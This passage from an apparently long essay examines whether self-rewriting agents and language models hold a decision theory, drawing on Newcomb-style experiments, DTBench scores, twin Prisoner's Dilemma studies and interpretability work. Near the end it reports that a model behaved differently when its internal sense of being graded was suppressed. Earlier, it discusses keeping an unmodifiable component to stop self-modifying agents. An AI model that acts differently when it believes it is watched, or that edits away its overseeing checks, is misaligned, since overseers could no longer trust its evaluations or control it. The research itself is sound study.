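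The SWE-bench scores have another weakness. Zhang and colleagues used the Verified version because people had filtered it to leave only solvable tasks. But in February 2026 OpenAI announced that at least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions, and that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), Epoch AI also rates the benchmark as flawed. The original and evolved agents used the same language model, so memorised answers alone can't explain the gain, though better tools might help a model use what it remembers. The Polyglot results are better evidence that the agents improved, because that test is less widely used and models are less likely to have trained on it.

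### What the rewriting agents changed

The evolved agents had better tools and ways of working. They could view particular lines of a file and replace a piece of text, whereas the original agent always handled whole files. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and used another language model to pick the best solution. The weights of the agents' own language model stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which the agents couldn't edit.

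Later systems made more of the process editable. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the DGM relies on skill at coding being the same as skill at self-improvement. This is plausible when the task is coding, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at rewriting its own program. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications in a single program, and can edit both. The extended system, DGM-Hyperagents, still keeps an archive and tests each new agent.

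*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several related designs. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea, since his target theorem also counts the later rewrites that a change makes possible. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself as it works on a software problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that as more of the process becomes editable, it gets harder to ensure that the agents keep improving and don't degenerate. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.

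The DGM's agents changed their decision procedures, for example by producing several solutions and selecting the best one instead of submitting their first attempt. But Zhang and colleagues report nothing like a switch from CDT to EDT, and their tests couldn't have rewarded one. In an ordinary coding task, an agent's act is correlated only with things it causes, so the main decision theories recommend the same act.

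The result could be different if the tests included a predictor that examined each new agent before filling the boxes. One-boxers would earn far more on average, so the system would pick them as parents more often, even if nobody had written a decision theory into it. Unlike the Gödel machine, the DGM tests each agent after the rewrite, so every predictor would examine the new program. One-boxers would therefore spread through the archive without the exception that a CDT agent makes for predictions made before the switch.

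## Looking for a decision theory in trained systems

If one-boxers spread through a self-rewriting system's archive, their choices alone wouldn't show that any of them had come to store EDT, because one-boxers could differ in their procedures as much as the three two-boxing agents in the first section did.

### What behaviour leaves open

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which beliefs and goals an observer could attribute to a system if the observer knew how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An attribution consists of an imagined environment and an event in it that counts as success. It is permissible if the system's behaviour makes success as likely as possible in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it can be quite unlike the real one.

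Every system has at least one permissible attribution. Some attributions are trivial because they make success certain whatever the system does, so any behaviour is optimal. But every deterministic system also has an attribution for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, we could attribute to the two-boxing lookup table the goal of succeeding in an environment where it believes taking both boxes is the only way to succeed, even though the table itself contains no such belief or goal.

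Behaviour doesn't determine how the beliefs change either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution fits a system now, an updated version will fit it after the next observation. This update assumes that the system hasn't succeeded yet, though it may have succeeded without noticing. But from any attribution they can construct another that has the same chances of success, updates by ordinary conditioning, and also fits everything the system does.

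An observer can rule out the less plausible attributions by assuming, for instance, that the system believes roughly what people have told it. Inferring a decision theory from choices always requires some assumption of this kind.

### Problems that separate the theories

If an agent accepts the description of a problem, two problems are enough to separate EDT, CDT and FDT. Each theory gives a different pair of answers to the original Newcomb's problem and the transparent version. Two more problems can serve as checks:

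| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, full box | XOR Blackmail | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Pay | Abstain, unless the agent already knows its own desires |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Refuse | Smoke |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Refuse | Smoke |

An agent that gave FDT's answers to all four problems could still be a lookup table with four rows. It could also be following updateless EDT, which gives the same answers as FDT in at least the first three.

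A choice also depends on the agent's subjective model. An EDT agent that doesn't believe the predictor works will two-box, just as a CDT agent does. A tester can address this by varying the predictor's accuracy, since an EDT agent switches to one-boxing as the accuracy rises and a CDT agent never does. But a language model's training data may include hundreds of discussions of Newcomb's problem, some with calculations of the accuracy at which the switch occurs. Unfamiliar problems are a better test, though a model could pass by recognising a disguised Newcomb's problem and giving the answer it associates with the original.

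Copies are a harder case, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but they may still make different choices. Call this probability g. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, EDT's recommendation depends on what the agent believes about g:

| Belief about g | Chance that the twin cooperates if the agent does | Same chance if the agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
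|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | $2 | $1 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | $1.33 | $1.67 |
| Exactly ½ | ½ | ½ | $1 | $2 |

An EDT agent that knows its own tendencies well enough therefore defects against an exact copy of itself, which is Eells's argument about self-knowledge. So a model that defects against its twin isn't necessarily following CDT.

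### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse (2021) asked what an agent learns to do in Newcomblike problems if nobody gives it a decision theory. They studied value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each act from experience and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. The reward in ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the situation and the act, but in their environments it can also depend on the agent's policy, including the probability that the agent chooses each act.

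*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a small version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A perfect predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and puts $10 in the opaque box with probability p.

| p | Average reward when the agent one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes |
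|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $6 |
| 0 | $0 | $1 |

At every value of p, two-boxing pays the learner $1 more than one-boxing. The learner two-boxes more and more often, so the opaque box is full less and less often, and the learner ends up earning $1 a round instead of the $10 it would have earned by always one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues proved that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it sometimes takes is a best act for an agent that has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is ratifiable, but always one-boxing isn't, because an agent with that policy always faces a full box and would get $11 by taking both.

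The outcome of such training depends on what the predictor reads, so this result doesn't prove that the training produces CDT agents. Oesterheld and colleagues' auction agent, described in the section on selecting procedures, learned to one-box because its predictor foresaw each individual choice. Against that predictor, one-boxing averages $10 and two-boxing averages $1, so a value-based learner would also learn to one-box. With either predictor, the learner stores only a list of average payoffs, not a decision theory. Its two-boxing isn't specific evidence of CDT, since an EDT agent that knew p exactly would also two-box against a predictor that reads only p.

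Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where it expects to find the agent. Suppose surviving is worth 10, travelling to Aleppo subtracts 2, and Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent does. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, Aleppo is worth 8 − 10p and Damascus is worth 10p. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo 40% of the time, which makes each city worth 4.

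A learner that takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from rare experiments, can't hold its probability at 40%. While it nearly always goes to Damascus, Death waits there, so Aleppo looks better. Once it switches, Death moves to Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. Bell and colleagues found that the environments they studied always have a ratifiable policy, but that learners can't always converge to it.

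### An agent that compares policies

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that evaluates whole policies instead of individual actions. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant for agents whose models can't contain the true environment. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its models, it keeps the whole set and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them.

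In their Newcomb experiment, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy α, so it has nothing to learn. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which gives the agent an average reward of

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The best policy is to always one-box if α is above 0.55 and always two-box if it is below. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that it also chose the best policy in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, some versions of which require random choices.

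They credit infra-Bayesianism with getting the right answer for the right reason. But the agent has only one model for each policy here, so considering the worst case makes no difference. The result comes from comparing policies, and an agent running updateless CDT or updateless EDT on the same payoffs would do equally well. They acknowledge that ordinary EDT also favours one-boxing when the predictor is accurate.

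Their other experiments are more useful for the question of how to identify a procedure. They compared the agent with an ordinary Bayesian one, which gives every model a probability and averages over them. Both agents repeatedly chose between two slot machines:

- When both agents started with the same probabilities and no further uncertainty, their choices coincided exactly in all four environments.
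- When an unknown process set one machine's chance of paying out between 30% and 70% and the other's between 40% and 80%, the infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second machine, which guarantees at least 40%. A Bayesian agent that considered all the allowed chances equally likely would do the same.
- When the better machine might contain a trap that cost 1,000, the agents behaved almost identically as long as the Bayesian agent thought traps were very likely.

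The agents performed differently when the Bayesian agent gave traps a probability of only 1%. In worlds where traps were common, its catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In worlds where traps were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6 relative to the best policy, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues could interpret these differences because they had written both agents and chosen the Bayesian agent's starting probabilities, but nobody has that information about a trained network.

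### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can ask language models about decision theory directly. In 2024, Oesterheld et al. introduced a dataset of such questions, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a particular theory recommends in a given situation. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend one-boxing, and decision theorists disagree about the answers.

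*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. A model with that score can work out what EDT and CDT recommend, but this does not show that either theory affects what the model does. A reader could work out the same recommendations from the textbook on the calculator's disk, even though the textbook had no effect on what the calculator did.

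The attitude questions bear more directly on the model's own choices. Oesterheld and co-authors found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Better reasoning may lead models towards EDT, or more capable models may have absorbed more writing by people who favour one-boxing. The trend is much more consistent among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's, which suggests that training data or methods have some influence.

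A high EDT score also doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT, because the two agree on most of the questions. A model's disagreements with EDT could still show that it follows FDT, but most of Opus 4.7's don't seem to. Emery Cooper, who checked the dataset's answers, reviewed 17 questions where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper thinks that EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so FDT can't explain those disagreements. EDT conflicts with the updateless theories on only two.

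In one of the 13, which resembled the smoking lesion problem, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. Cooper thinks both EDT and FDT recommend the equivalent of smoking there, once we account for the agent's self-knowledge. Cooper also set aside 16 questions that partly measure something else, such as whether the model accepts a particular argument for a theory. The published scores understate how often the model agrees with EDT if they include those questions.

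### Cooperation between similar agents

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the two players were, and each model made ten choices at each score.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and reaches always at a score between 60% and 80% |
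| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of choices when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, with a slow rise |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

To compare this with EDT, we must decide what a score s means. If s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, then with the payoffs from the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has one of s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s. EDT favours cooperating when s is above 75%. If s is instead the probability that the other player follows the agent's reasoning, and that player otherwise defects, the expected payoffs are 2s for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the threshold is 50%. Kundu and colleagues found that the models usually reasoned in the second way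 and occasionally in the first. CDT favours defecting at every score under either interpretation.

Kundu and colleagues turn the second reading into a definition of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, all players use the same strategy, and none would gain by switching to another if each of the others would make the same switch with probability b. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching alone. If b is 1, the players must use the strategy that works best when everyone uses it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above one half. Kundu and colleagues offer the definition as a description of how models behave and leave open whether behaving this way is rational.

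The six models in the top row of the table do roughly what EDT recommends, but other results fit EDT badly. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference.

The clearest mismatch with EDT came when the prompt named the test behind the score. Two of the ten tests compared random die rolls or coin tosses. Their scores are no evidence about the other player's choice, so under EDT a score of 100% gives no more reason to cooperate than a score of 0%. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, but at a score of 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. A simpler rule, such as cooperating with anyone described as similar, seems to fit the five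 models' choices at least as well as EDT does.

The models were also poor judges of similarity. In one test, Kundu and colleagues compared the models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. When the researchers calculated similarity from how often the answers agreed, the models almost always defected, and the average payoff was 1.02. When each model instead read the other's answers and explanations and rated the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. An agent following EDT could make the same mistake, because the ratings are part of its subjective model, not the theory.

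### What models say about their choices

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. All the players often appealed to maximising their own payoff. As the similarity score rose, up to 96% of the reasoning used "superrationality", the idea that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. The reasoning rarely showed concern for the players' total welfare, so generosity probably isn't the main reason they cooperated. GPT 5.4 mini, which never cooperated, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence.

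The written reasoning therefore matches the choices fairly well. But the model could be repeating a familiar argument alongside a choice it would have made anyway. A more direct test would be to replace the argument partway through and see whether the choice changes with it.

Models' self-reports need the same caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its self-reports. In tests of its welfare, it repeatedly asked Anthropic to check these reports against evidence of its internal states.

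Training can change choices and stated views together. Suppose a developer samples many answers from one model to a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, scores each by its average payoff against the others, and reinforces the answers that score above average. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer earns $1.80 and a defecting one earns 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80. Training therefore favours defection, even though the model would earn more if all its answers cooperated.

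After researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games of this kind, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, although the training prompts never mentioned decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and two changed from CDT to EDT. This is some evidence that the same thing inside the model affects both what it does and what it says about decision theory.

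However, the effect depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained model answered yes 18 times out of 20, up from none before training. When they asked whether the forum LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that problem, the model answered no every time, both before and after training. An interpreter that consulted a single slot should have given consistent answers to these questions.

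### Looking inside the network

Behaviour can't show whether a network has anything like the interpreter's slot, but researchers can also look at its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output. To find a stored decision theory, they would have to identify a part of the network's activity or weights and show that changing it has the right effects:

- The network's choices change in problems where the theories disagree, including unfamiliar ones.
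- Its choices stay the same in ordinary problems, where the theories agree.
- Its answers about the predictor's accuracy and the order of events stay the same. Otherwise the change has altered its subjective model.
- It becomes no more or less generous to strangers. Otherwise the change may have affected its values.

Researchers have met part of this standard for plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its designers hadn't programmed it to plan. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activations for each square, which way the network would later move or push a box there. When they changed the activations to represent a different route, the network often took that route.

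This is good evidence that the network stores a plan, uses it and revises it. But the plan only specifies which acts the network will take, not how it evaluates them, which is what a decision theory determines. Replacing one route with another is like overwriting "one-box" in the interpreter's memory while leaving "CDT" in the slot. We couldn't identify the network's decision theory from Sokoban anyway, because nothing in the game predicts the player.

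*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading to that word. The experiment shows that the model holds several options and builds a sentence towards one of them, but it doesn't identify the rule for choosing among them.

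Interventions can also change what a model represents about its situation. Anthropic's system card reports that suppressing Mythos 5's internal representation of being graded changed how the model communicated during coding tasks. In terms of the interpreter, the intervention edits the subjective model M. A CDT agent would also act differently if its beliefs about being graded changed, so the result isn't evidence about which decision theory the model uses.

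None of these three studies identifies EDT or CDT inside a network. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested would be a natural place to look, especially Gemma, whose weights are public and whose cooperation rises sharply with the similarity score. Researchers could compare Gemma's activations just below and just above the score at which cooperation rises. They would probably first find a representation of the score itself, or of how likely the other player is to cooperate. To find a decision theory, they would have to change the model's choice while holding those representations fixed.
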